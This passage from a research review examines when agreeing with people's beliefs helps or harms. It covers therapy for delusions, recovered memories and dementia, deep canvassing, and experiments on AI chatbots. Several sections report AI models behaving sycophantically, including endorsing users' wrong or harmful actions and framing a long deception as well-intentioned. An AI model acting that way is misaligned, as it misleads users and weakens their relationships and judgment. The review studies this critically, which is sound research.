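Several trials compared CBT with befriending, in which a therapist spends about as much time chatting with the patient about neutral subjects. *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* (2021) notes that CBT had not done better than befriending by the end of treatment in earlier trials. Regular friendly company may therefore account for much of the benefit, and a befriender provides that company without disputing or supporting the delusion.

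The Feeling Safe Programme was designed to improve treatment for persecutory delusions. Its therapists work on things that keep the fear going, such as worry, poor sleep and low self-confidence, and help patients return to places they have been avoiding so they can learn how safe they are. In a trial of 130 patients, the programme reduced conviction in the delusion more than befriending did (d = 0.86). The team that designed the programme also ran the trial, so the result needs to be repeated by other teams. But it suggests patients can become much less certain of a delusion when they have a chance to gather their own evidence against it.

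### Memories that therapists helped to make

In the 1980s and 1990s some therapists came to believe that depression, eating disorders and many other problems were signs of childhood sexual abuse that the client had forgotten. They used hypnosis, dream interpretation and guided imagery to recover the memories. In recovered-memory therapy, unlike in the other cases here, the therapist often suggested the belief, then affirmed whatever the client came up with and encouraged her to add detail. If she doubted a memory, the therapist could treat her doubt as a sign of how painful the abuse had been, much as the confrontational counsellors treated disagreement as denial.

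Poole, Lindsay and colleagues surveyed American and British psychologists for *Psychotherapy and the Recovery of Memories of Childhood Sexual Abuse* (1995). Of those who replied, 71% had used at least one technique to help clients recover suspected memories of abuse, and about a quarter gave answers suggesting that they focused on recovering memories.

*Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy* (Patihis and Pendergrast, 2019) surveyed 2,326 American adults. 9% said they had seen a therapist who raised the possibility of repressed abuse, and 5% said they had recovered memories in therapy of abuse they hadn't known about. Those whose therapist had raised the possibility were 20 times as likely to report recovering such memories. Some therapists may have raised it because the client had already hinted at abuse, so suggestion may not explain the whole difference.

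Experiments show that suggestion can create memories. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood events and told them that a relative had supplied all four. The one about getting lost in a shopping mall was invented. About a quarter came to remember it at least in part. In a 2023 replication with 123 people, the figure was 35%.

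Psychologists disagree about how far this applies to therapy. Brewin and Andrews, who reviewed such experiments in 2017, estimated that only about 15% of participants developed what most people would call a full memory. Getting lost is also an ordinary event for a child, and researchers can't ethically try to plant a memory of abuse. But a client might spend years with a therapist she trusts, compared with two or three interviews in an experiment.

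Researchers also disagree about whether people can forget real abuse and remember it later. In a 1994 study, Linda Williams interviewed 129 women whose childhood abuse appeared in hospital records from about 17 years earlier, and 38% did not mention it. Some may have forgotten, though others may have been too young to remember or unwilling to tell an interviewer. In *The Reality of Recovered Memories* (2007), Geraerts and colleagues found independent corroboration for 45% of people who had always remembered their abuse and 37% of those who had recovered the memory outside therapy, but for none of the 16 who had recovered it in therapy. Abuse often leaves no corroborating evidence, so some of those 16 memories could still be true, and a therapist who dismissed every recovered memory would also do harm.

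The best-known figures on what happened to clients come from Washington State's compensation programme for crime victims, where a nurse reviewed 30 claims based on recovered memories. Three claimants had been suicidal before recovering their first memory, and 20 were afterwards. The review had no comparison group, and people whose real memories surface might also become suicidal. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the promise that recovering memories would make clients better.

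A therapist can help without deciding what happened. She can take a client's distress seriously and tell the client that neither of them can know from the memory alone whether it is accurate. She can also avoid pressing for more detail, which could lead the client to invent it.

### Dementia and beliefs that can't be corrected

An 88-year-old woman with dementia asks when her mother is coming to fetch her. If a nurse truthfully answers that her mother died forty years ago, the woman may grieve as though she had just heard the news, forget it within the hour and ask again. Correcting her may be cruel, and she will probably learn nothing from it.

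Naomi Feil, an American social worker, developed validation therapy for people with dementia. She thought that carers should respond to the emotion behind a confused remark instead of correcting it. If a woman asks for her dead mother, a nurse might say, "You're missing your mother. What was she like?" This is validation as this report uses the term, because the nurse responds to the woman's feeling without telling her that her mother is alive. Saying "She'll be here after lunch" would be endorsement, and carers disagree much more about lies of that kind. Feil's method is unrelated to the comprehensive validation therapy in Linehan's heroin trial.

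There is very little evidence that Feil's method works. Cochrane's *Validation therapy for dementia* (2003) found only three trials, with 116 patients in all, and couldn't combine their results because the trials used different comparisons and measures. In one, patients given validation therapy behaved better after six weeks than those given usual care. In another, they were less depressed after a year than patients given ordinary social contact. Because there were so many comparisons and so few patients, the reviewers drew no conclusion about whether the therapy helps. The case for leaving the belief alone therefore depends mainly on the distress that correction can cause.

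The man who thinks he hit a cyclist can learn from leaving a question unanswered, but the woman probably can't. He keeps asking because the relief wears off, while she keeps asking because she has forgotten the answer, so withholding it won't break a habit. His therapist hopes he will recover, whereas her carers are trying to give her a tolerable afternoon. Her carers also control most of what she could do to act on her belief. If she tried to leave the building to meet her mother, they would have to stop her, however gently they had talked about it. None of this applies to someone in the early stages of dementia who can still remember and use a correction.

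### Agreement, relief or repetition

Collusion could do harm because the helper endorses something false, removes a discomfort the client needed to face, or colludes repeatedly. How much each matters seems to depend on the problem.

Endorsing a falsehood can't be the whole explanation for the harm, since the wife was right about the pothole every time. Relief, in turn, is a poor explanation for the harm in recovered-memory cases, because affirming the memory often made clients feel much worse. The damage there came from treating a guess about the past as established fact.

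Relief isn't always harmful. The healthy people in Salkovskis and Kobori's study took comfort from reassurance and got on with their day, and the supportive partners in Neal and Radomsky's gave comfort without settling the question. Comfort is probably harmful when it depends on getting an answer. A child who calms down only after her father promises that nobody will break in learns that she needs the promise. If he instead sits with her for a minute and tells her she can cope, she may calm down just as much and learn that she can manage without it. Exposure and response prevention, the standard psychological treatment for OCD, is based on the same reasoning. Patients face what they fear and hold back from the compulsion.

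Ordinary reassurance becomes part of the illness when it is repeated, though a first question usually deserves a proper answer. False memories also tend to grow as a person repeatedly imagines the event. But agreeing even once can do harm if the belief could lead to something irreversible. If a therapist agrees that a client's father abused her, or that the neighbours are spying, the client may act on it that evening.

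No experiment has cleanly separated the effects of giving one answer, unlimited answers, and support without an answer. Neal and Radomsky came close, but they compared support with refusal and had no group whose partners kept reassuring them. A fuller test would randomly assign people with OCD to one of the three conditions and count their questions over the following week.

In the meantime, helpers need to know both whether the answer is true and how often the person has asked. The wife can keep count, but an assistant that keeps no record of earlier conversations can't. Karr observes that chatbots go on reassuring people at any hour, long after a skilled therapist would have seen that it was doing harm.

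## What makes people revise a belief in conversation

A helper who refuses to endorse a false belief still has to decide how to respond to it. Warmth might make the other person less defensive, evidence might give them a reason to reconsider, and confrontation might make the belief harder to defend. In the best experiments on conversation, evidence accounted for most of the change when the belief was about facts. Personal stories slightly reduced prejudice in a setting where arguments had no detectable effect. But nobody in these experiments was hostile, and the researchers mostly measured stated beliefs rather than later behavior.

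### Calming someone down

DBT therapists hope that validation will calm a client enough to learn. Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) tested whether validation calms people. They gave 70 students a stressful mental arithmetic task, then randomly assigned them to receive validating or invalidating feedback. They recorded the students' mood, heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress.

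According to *The who and what of validation*, students who received invalidating feedback had a worse mood afterward, and their heart rate and skin conductance rose. Among students who received validating feedback, heart rate fell, mood didn't change significantly, and skin conductance rose less steeply. Erikson (2011) summarizes the results more favorably in *Evaluating the Effect of Interpersonal Responding on Emotional Sensitivity and Reactivity*, a dissertation supervised by Fruzzetti, saying that validation reduced both physical and self-reported arousal. Both accounts describe only two groups, so the difference between them could mean that validation calmed people, that invalidation upset them, or both.

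In *The Power of Invalidating Communication* (2016), Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues gave 90 healthy volunteers arithmetic that nobody could finish in the time allowed. One group then heard validating replies, such as "I felt exactly the same way when I did the task". A second group heard invalidating replies, such as "nobody else has said that they felt that way". For comparison, a third group described their feelings on an online form and got no reply.

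Heart rate rose over the session in the invalidated group compared with the other two. But the people who received validation were no calmer than those who received no reply. Eight of the ten volunteers who said they wouldn't take part again had been in the invalidated group. Avoiding dismissive remarks seems to have mattered more than adding sympathetic ones.

That may not hold for someone in real distress. The researchers screened out people with psychological problems, and the volunteers who got no reply already felt fairly well understood. They averaged 4.18 out of 5 on a scale of perceived validation, compared with 4.75 in the validated group, so sympathy could add little.

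The effect may also depend on the emotion. In *The who and what of validation*, 126 students imagined being rejected, and a computer then told them that either 90% or 10% of other people had felt the same way. Students who found their emotions hard to manage got a bigger lift from validation when they felt ashamed or sad, and a smaller one when they felt afraid. The researchers had predicted that validating anger would make people feel worse, but only eight of the validated students felt mainly anger or disgust, too few to test this well.

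Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* describes another set of experiments, in which students talked about a time they had been furious, for example with a roommate or an unfaithful partner. The experimenter replied with remarks like "Of course you'd be angry about that" or "Why would that make you so angry?" The questionnaires measured the students' mood, but not whether they still thought the other person was in the wrong.

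None of these experiments measured whether people changed their beliefs, so they can't show that validation persuades anyone. A kind reply could calm the woman with the silent sister but leave her just as sure that the silence means contempt. She might even feel better because she mistook sympathy for agreement. Being calm may make her more willing to listen, but she would still need a reason to change her mind.

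### Stories on the doorstep

Political campaigners have tried to persuade people by listening to them, a method called deep canvassing. The canvasser has a longer conversation than usual with a voter, asks about the voter's experiences and doesn't criticise the answers. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) tested what happens when canvassers leave out this uncritical discussion of voters' experiences.

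In autumn 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California visited voters to talk about immigrants living in the United States without authorisation. The researchers had randomly assigned the voters to one of three conversations:

- In the full version, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion and told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were one. They asked the voter about a time when someone had shown them compassion. If the voter said something hostile about immigrants, the canvasser didn't condemn it. The canvasser then corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies.
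- The shorter version kept the corrections and arguments but dropped the exchange of stories.
- The third version was a one-minute chat about something unrelated, such as housing.

Canvassers reached 2,374 voters. The voters also answered online surveys, presented as unrelated to the visits, up to about four and a half months later. Averaged over the surveys, the full conversation improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations compared with the unrelated chat. The version without stories improved them by 0.02, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant.

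These effects are small. An effect of 0.08 puts the average voter ahead of about 53% of the comparison group. The share of welcoming policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. Some people closed the door early, and among those who started the conversation, the full version had an estimated effect of 0.12. Still, the effects of most methods for reducing prejudice wear off within days, and these lasted for months after an election campaign in which the president repeatedly warned voters about immigrants.

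Kalla and Broockman think that people resist arguments partly because they can tell that someone is trying to persuade them. An argument is also easier to dispute than someone's account of what happened to a friend. For example, a voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they will still compete for jobs.

The experiment doesn't show that warmth made the difference, though. The full conversation was also longer, averaging 11 minutes compared with 5 for the shorter one. A voter who hears how a particular family came to the country also learns something, besides being treated kindly. And the experiment had no version in which canvassers scolded people, so we can't tell how much harm that would have done.

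A second experiment, on attitudes to transgender people, gives some reason to think the content of the stories mattered. Canvassers showed voters a video in which a transgender woman describes a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet. The effect was 0.08 whether or not the canvasser and voter also swapped their own stories. Voters apparently didn't need to tell a story themselves, though the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference between the two versions. Kalla and Broockman (2023) later distinguished several uses of stories in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* and found support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group.

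### Removing one feature at a time

Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether evidence persuades, because many psychologists thought believers were largely immune to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with an AI model reduced belief in people's chosen theories by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments. The reduction was still there two months later.

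The AI had given people evidence, but it was also polite, seemed neutral, wrote at length and answered every objection, and any of these features could have explained why belief fell. So Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments, with 2,193 American adults in total, and removed the features one at a time. The less belief falls without a feature, the more the effect depended on that feature.

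Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI model summarised the belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who rated it at least 50. In the first experiment, 1,290 people then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 and rated the same sentence again. The table shows the main versions.

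| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Debate | Participants read that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| Open persuasion | Participants read that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Information only | The AI had instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
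| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Two other versions changed how the researchers measured belief, and the results were similar to the baseline. Only the "no facts" version was clearly less effective.

In that version, the AI still had instructions to make clear that it thought the theory was false, so disagreement alone evidently achieved little. The AI also tried hard to persuade people in other ways, using far more stories and analogies than at baseline, acknowledging their feelings and asking them to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

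The researchers had another AI model rate the opening reply in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies. The "no facts" replies had as much rapport as the baseline replies, but belief fell by only about a third as much. The "information only" replies had much less rapport, by 1.42 standard deviations, but belief fell by about as much as at baseline. This comparison is the best evidence here that warmth wasn't producing the change, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. In a separate analysis of individual conversations, replies with more facts and evidence also went with larger falls in belief, while the link with rapport was close to zero.

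However, the instructions for the "no facts" version also ruled out logic, critical thinking and alternative explanations. The experiment therefore shows that people needed some kind of evidence or reasoning, but not which kind. They didn't seem to need much, since the short replies contained about a third fewer factual claims and worked at least as well.

### What the debate condition tested

For the debate group, the researchers changed only what participants read beforehand, which said that each side would try to persuade the other. GPT-4 had the same instructions as at baseline, which didn't tell it to be harsh. Like everyone else, participants in the debate group also read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", so they expected an argument but not an unpleasant one. The result therefore doesn't show that a combative AI persuades people as well as a friendly one.

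The result suggests that evidence can change people's minds even when they know they are in a dispute. It doesn't show how people respond to sarcasm or contempt, or to an assistant that tells them they are in denial.

Even the effect of the framing is uncertain. The comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. The debate version may have reduced belief by anywhere from 3.6 points less than the baseline to 4.9 points more. So a debate could be a third less persuasive than an ordinary conversation, and an experiment this size might well miss the difference. It might also miss a modest effect of warmth.

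In the second experiment, a control group talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 in the baseline conversation, which used the newer GPT-5.2. A third group read a single message from the AI that addressed their reasons for believing the theory, and couldn't reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the effect of the full conversation. A single message gives the AI little opportunity to build a relationship or wear someone down, so most of the effect must have come from the message's content.

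People who trusted AI more changed their ratings more, but the effect was still about 11 points among those with fairly low trust. In related work by Boissin and colleagues (2025), people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as those who knew they were talking to an AI. A well-informed person might therefore change beliefs as much as an AI does, although few people could answer detailed claims about whichever theory a stranger named.

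Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, the average rating fell from 80.5 at baseline to 69.6, still well on the "true" side of the scale. Of those who started above the midpoint, 16.5% ended below it, compared with 23% in the second experiment. The sample is also a limitation. Participants had signed up for online studies without knowing the subject, and the most committed believers may not take part in such studies at all.

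### A chatbot that always disagrees

Costello and colleagues always had the AI dispute the user's belief. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the chatbot's stance in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection, and randomly assigned each student one of three chatbots. One always opposed the student's view, another always supported it, and the third offered an argument on each side. All three used GPT-3.5, which was an old model by the time the study came out.

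After the conversation, 59% of students with the opposing chatbot had changed their stated position, compared with 31% with the balanced one and 33% with the supportive one. The difference between the opposing and balanced groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the opposing and supportive groups was not, although the paper's summary table lists it as significant.

Even the significant difference is weak evidence. Its p-value was about .03, which would not have been significant under the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers used for a different outcome in the same paper. The measure also calls for caution, because a third of the students changed their position after talking to the supportive chatbot, which agreed with everything they said. Any change counted, including one from "I agree" to "I'm not sure", so some students probably had no firm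 opinion to begin with.

The opposing chatbot said that it understood but disagreed, and then gave a reason, so it wasn't rude either. It also gave students more arguments against their view than the other chatbots did, so any advantage could have come from the arguments rather than the disagreement itself.

Students trusted the opposing chatbot less, rating it 4.56 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.49 for the balanced chatbot and 5.17 for the supportive one. One problem was that it opposed whatever the student currently thought, so its position depended on the student's view and not on the facts, just as it would if it always agreed. It switched sides if a student came to agree with it, and one student found it unreliable for that reason.

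The students then discussed the same question with someone who began by disagreeing with them and was secretly working for the researchers. Those who had used the supportive chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had used the opposing one. People may concede more after someone has agreed with them, or the students may have been copying the chatbot's manner. The analysis treated 502 exchanges from 83 people as independent, so the difference is probably less certain than the analysis suggests. The students may also have agreed out of politeness without changing their minds.

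### Conspiracies, prejudices and drinking

In doorstep conversations, stories changed people's views and arguments didn't, while the reverse was largely true for conspiracy theories. The obvious explanation is that the researchers were trying to change different things. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked may rely on a detail such as the flag standing out when there is no wind, and the AI can explain that a rod along the top held it up. Kalla and Broockman's surveys asked, among other things, whether people would mind living near undocumented immigrants, and a voter could accept every statistic about immigration and still mind.

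But the target is probably not the whole explanation. Costello and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which facts mattered for political opinions too. Lin and colleagues found that AI canvassers became much less persuasive about elections in Canada and Poland when they couldn't make factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, on British political issues, telling an AI to use many facts was the most effective strategy they tried. The doorstep canvassers had prepared talking points for everyone, whereas the AI in the conspiracy experiments answered the reasons each person had just given. The canvassers' arguments may have failed partly because they didn't address those voters' own reasons.

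Drinking is different again because a man can know exactly what alcohol is doing to his liver and keep drinking, either because it helps him sleep or because all his friends drink. In Miller's 1993 trial, the confrontational counsellors added pressure without adding facts. Hot seat sessions went further by attacking the patient's character. GPT-4 argued against claims about the moon landing or the September 11 attacks, which people can give up without admitting that something is wrong with them.

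These studies are therefore compatible with the clinical trials, since contradicting a factual belief with good evidence can work even if berating a drinker does not.

The outcomes differ too. Drinkers in the trials had to drink less, which is much harder than moving a slider from 80 to 70. A woman might become less sure that vaccines are part of a plot and still never book a vaccination. A voter might support legal status for immigrants in a survey and vote for a candidate who opposes it. In research on motivational interviewing, clients' arguments for change were only weakly linked to their later behavior. What people say at the end of a conversation with an AI may predict their behavior just as weakly.

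Many beliefs that people bring to an assistant also lack the kind of evidence that persuaded people in Costello and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text about the moon landing, but no model's training data explains why a particular woman's sister has stopped answering her messages. An assistant can still use Socratic questioning to help the woman test her belief, but she would probably have to call her sister to get the facts that could settle the matter.

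## Experiments with agreeing and challenging chatbots

When someone asks an assistant about a quarrel, it usually has only their side and little evidence to offer, so its influence may depend heavily on whether it agrees with them. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that agree with them, stay neutral or disagree. People whose chatbot agreed with them about a quarrel were surer that they were right, and less willing to make up, than people whose chatbot disapproved. The effects of agreement were smaller when compared with a neutral chatbot. In economic decisions, an ordinary chatbot that favoured people's first thoughts still moved them towards the middle. People generally liked agreement, but didn't want unlimited agreement.

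### How often models side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how readily 11 models endorse people's actions. They sent the models three sets of messages and had another AI model identify the replies that explicitly affirmed the user's action and those that explicitly did not.

One set contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the person's action in 39% of their answers to such questions. The paper reports that the models' average rate was 48% higher, or 49% in its summary. These figures seem to be percentage points, since the paper labels each model with its difference from the human rate. If so, the models endorsed the action in about 87% of their answers.

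Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. In one case, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

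The last set had 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The median model took an explicit side in only 1,432 of its replies, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of such replies. The median model therefore endorsed roughly a tenth of the harmful acts outright and gave no explicit verdict on most of them.

### Quarrels and apologies

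Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 Americans in total, to see how endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. The researchers had picked posts where Reddit users blamed the author and GPT-4o took the author's side. Participants read a reply that either affirmed the author's actions or agreed with the Reddit users.

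In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

| Effect of affirmation compared with disapproval (points) | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
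|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. A full point on a seven-point scale is still a large difference after one short conversation. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

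Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Such a reply might not prompt the woman with the silent sister to consider that her sister could be ill or ashamed.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared the agreeing chatbot with one that wasn't neutral. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the other chatbot in the imagined conflicts had instructions to be critical of the user but polite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who talk to nobody rate themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right, and that affirmation raises this to 5.2 while disapproval lowers it to 4.2. The experiment would find a difference of one point, although affirmation had added only 0.2. Without a group that talked to nobody, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from affirmation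 and how much from disapproval.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. They found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. For example, a user who has just described cutting off her sister may take "there are arguments on both sides" as approval.

It also matters who was right. Outside readers had blamed the author in the imagined conflicts, so it's reasonable to call extra confidence a distortion there, but nobody had judged the real conflicts. If a man's brother had stolen from him and the chatbot disapproved of his anger, becoming more willing to apologise would hardly be an improvement.

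One of the two experiments with imagined conflicts also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. Neither made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. People trusted a supposed human more than an AI, but affirmation influenced them just as much when they thought it came from a machine. For these outcomes, the reply's stance therefore mattered much more than its tone.

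### Liking it and not noticing it

In both the imagined and the real conflicts, people preferred the affirming chatbot. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted it somewhat more and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Developers who track ratings and return visits would therefore have a reason to keep such behaviour, or at least little reason to remove it. But these figures also come from comparing affirmation with disapproval, so they don't show that people would prefer affirmation to a balanced answer.

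Participants also failed to notice the bias. They rated the affirming and disapproving chatbots as equally objective (Stanford University, 2026). This may be because affirming replies seldom included a plain "you're right". One user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The reply sounds like analysis, but it presents the lie as well-intentioned.

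In one of the experiments, affirmation had a larger effect on people who thought its source was more objective, making them surer that they were right and even less willing to make amends. People can discount flattery when they recognize it, but they may take it for a second opinion if its tone is analytical.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 Americans that mainly compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one. All versions used GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone but different stances. The agreeing version supported the user's views and reasoning. The neutral version set out several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing. Two of the studies also included a challenging version, which questioned the user's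 views and offered counterarguments.

GPT-4o leans towards agreement even without instructions, so the researchers made it neutral by using a second pass to remove any validating or affirming language from its replies. This pass might have deleted validation, such as "three weeks is a long time to wait for an answer", along with endorsement, such as "you're right about your sister". So the agreeing version may have offered more validation as well as more endorsement than the neutral one, despite the identical instructions about tone.

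In one study, 228 people rated the support they would want with a personal problem. They valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77). They also valued recognition of their strengths more from people (d = 0.64), but they wanted practical advice about equally from both.

Another 391 people then discussed a problem with either the agreeing or the neutral version. The agreeing version got higher ratings for emotional support (d = 0.54), recognizing people's strengths (d = 0.73) and giving them confidence about what to do next (d = 0.39). Agreement evidently gave people more of what they usually look for in friends, but the two versions were rated about equally for practical advice (d = 0.07).

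In a third study, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally go to with the problem, and then talked to one of the two versions. Those who talked to the agreeing version expected it to take slightly more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The researchers measured these expectations but didn't follow the conversations people went on to have.

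Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment, with 1,099 people, that is closer to the work on quarrels. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the agreeing version didn't put more blame on the other person than people who had talked to the neutral version did. They were also no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

This result suggests that much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from disapproval making people doubt themselves, and less from affirmation making them surer. But the outcomes were different, and a woman may become less willing to call her sister without blaming her any more than before. If people take neutral replies as approval, the neutral group also received some approval, which would make agreement look less harmful than it is.

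### Three weeks of advice

The longest of the five studies followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to the agreeing, neutral or challenging version, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations, each about a topic they picked from a list of 16. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. In every topic, the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Uncritical agreement would probably do less harm in an average conversation, which may just be a request for a recipe.

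By the end, people in the agreeing group were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people in the neutral group, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20). This difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result deserves less confidence than a main outcome would. The agreeing group didn't spend less time with other people (d = -0.03).

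They had named four primary outcomes in advance, and three showed no significant difference between the agreeing and neutral groups:

- how well people felt that others understood them (d = -0.08)
- intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that they might be wrong (d = 0.01)
- how favourably they rated themselves compared with the average person (d = 0.06).

The fourth was how inclined people were to take personal problems to the AI rather than to friends and family. People in all the groups preferred friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the agreeing group (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't seem to have built up over weeks of use. Only people's sense that the AI understood them kept growing, and it grew fastest in the agreeing group.

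Ibrahim and colleagues think feeling understood explains the drop in satisfaction. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the agreeing group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. A friend who interrupts or forgets details may seem less satisfying after time with a chatbot that is always attentive. But the researchers randomised only the chatbot's stance, not how understood people felt, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

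During the three weeks, people in the agreeing group felt more certain of their views than people in the challenging group. They felt no more certain than people in the neutral group, although the earlier study had given the researchers reason to expect they would. This again suggests that challenge may lower confidence more than agreement raises it.

People in the agreeing group also found the conversations more helpful, felt better right after them and were more inclined to act on the advice, which was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user. But general emotional well-being was no better or worse with the agreeing version than with the neutral or challenging ones. An effect of 0.2 is too small for most individuals to notice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effect lasts, but nobody knows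 whether it would grow, level off or fade after the first month.

### Which chatbot people pick

In the last of the five studies, 500 people each described a personal problem and had a three-turn conversation about it with each of the three versions, in random order. The versions were labelled only A, B and C. Participants then picked the one they would most like to continue with.

Most people (54.6%) wanted to carry on with the agreeing version, compared with the roughly 33% expected if they had picked at random. The reported test statistic (χ² = 103.35) implies that the other two versions got 25% and 20.4%, but not which got which. So at least a fifth of people wanted to carry on with the challenging version.

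People who picked the agreeing version mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of styles probably won't be enough to protect them from sycophancy. The result does show that many people will choose agreement even when alternatives are available. But the majority was small, and people chose after three turns with each version. A chatbot that feels difficult for three turns might seem more useful by the tenth. Some of the agreeing version's advantage may also have come from sympathy, which the second pass had removed from the neutral replies. Many of the people who chose the agreeing version might have preferred a neutral one that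 validated their feelings.

An unpleasant tone can also make people dislike being challenged. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared chatbots with different styles of feedback, and some participants disliked having their choices questioned at all. One found it strange that a chatbot would question a decision not to vote. Others objected to the chatbot's attitude, calling it "snarky" or "rude". One participant said, "Offering better choices is one thing, offering them with that attitude was new." That person seems to have minded the tone more than the disagreement.

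### Political attitudes

Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots affect political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments. In the first, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that was sycophantic, disagreeable or given no special instructions, while a control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment used the same design for other political issues, with 1,019 people.

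The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to think better of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of personal advice had no significant effect on how people saw themselves.

The version without special instructions matters most for ordinary users because it is closest to what they get when they open an assistant. In their review of the literature, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments. Models instructed to flatter or oppose people did change those attitudes, but only sometimes. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe work by Sun and Wang (2026) on self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery made people trust the AI more but left their attitudes to the cars largely unchanged.

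### Economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had about 1,500 Americans each complete 10 of 30 tasks that economists often use to study decisions. Some tasks had correct answers, such as estimating someone's tax bill. Others depended on people's own preferences, such as choosing how much money to put into shares.

In one task, for example, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever they sent would double, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost. Before deciding, they said whether they were leaning towards sending a small or substantial amount. They then either decided straight away or first discussed the decision with an AI for about three minutes. The AI was GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had either ordinary instructions meant to make it resemble ChatGPT or extra instructions to help people feel confident about their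 leaning.

The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree with people and flatter them in all 30 tasks. One might expect that someone inclined to keep the money would now keep more, and someone inclined to be generous would send more.

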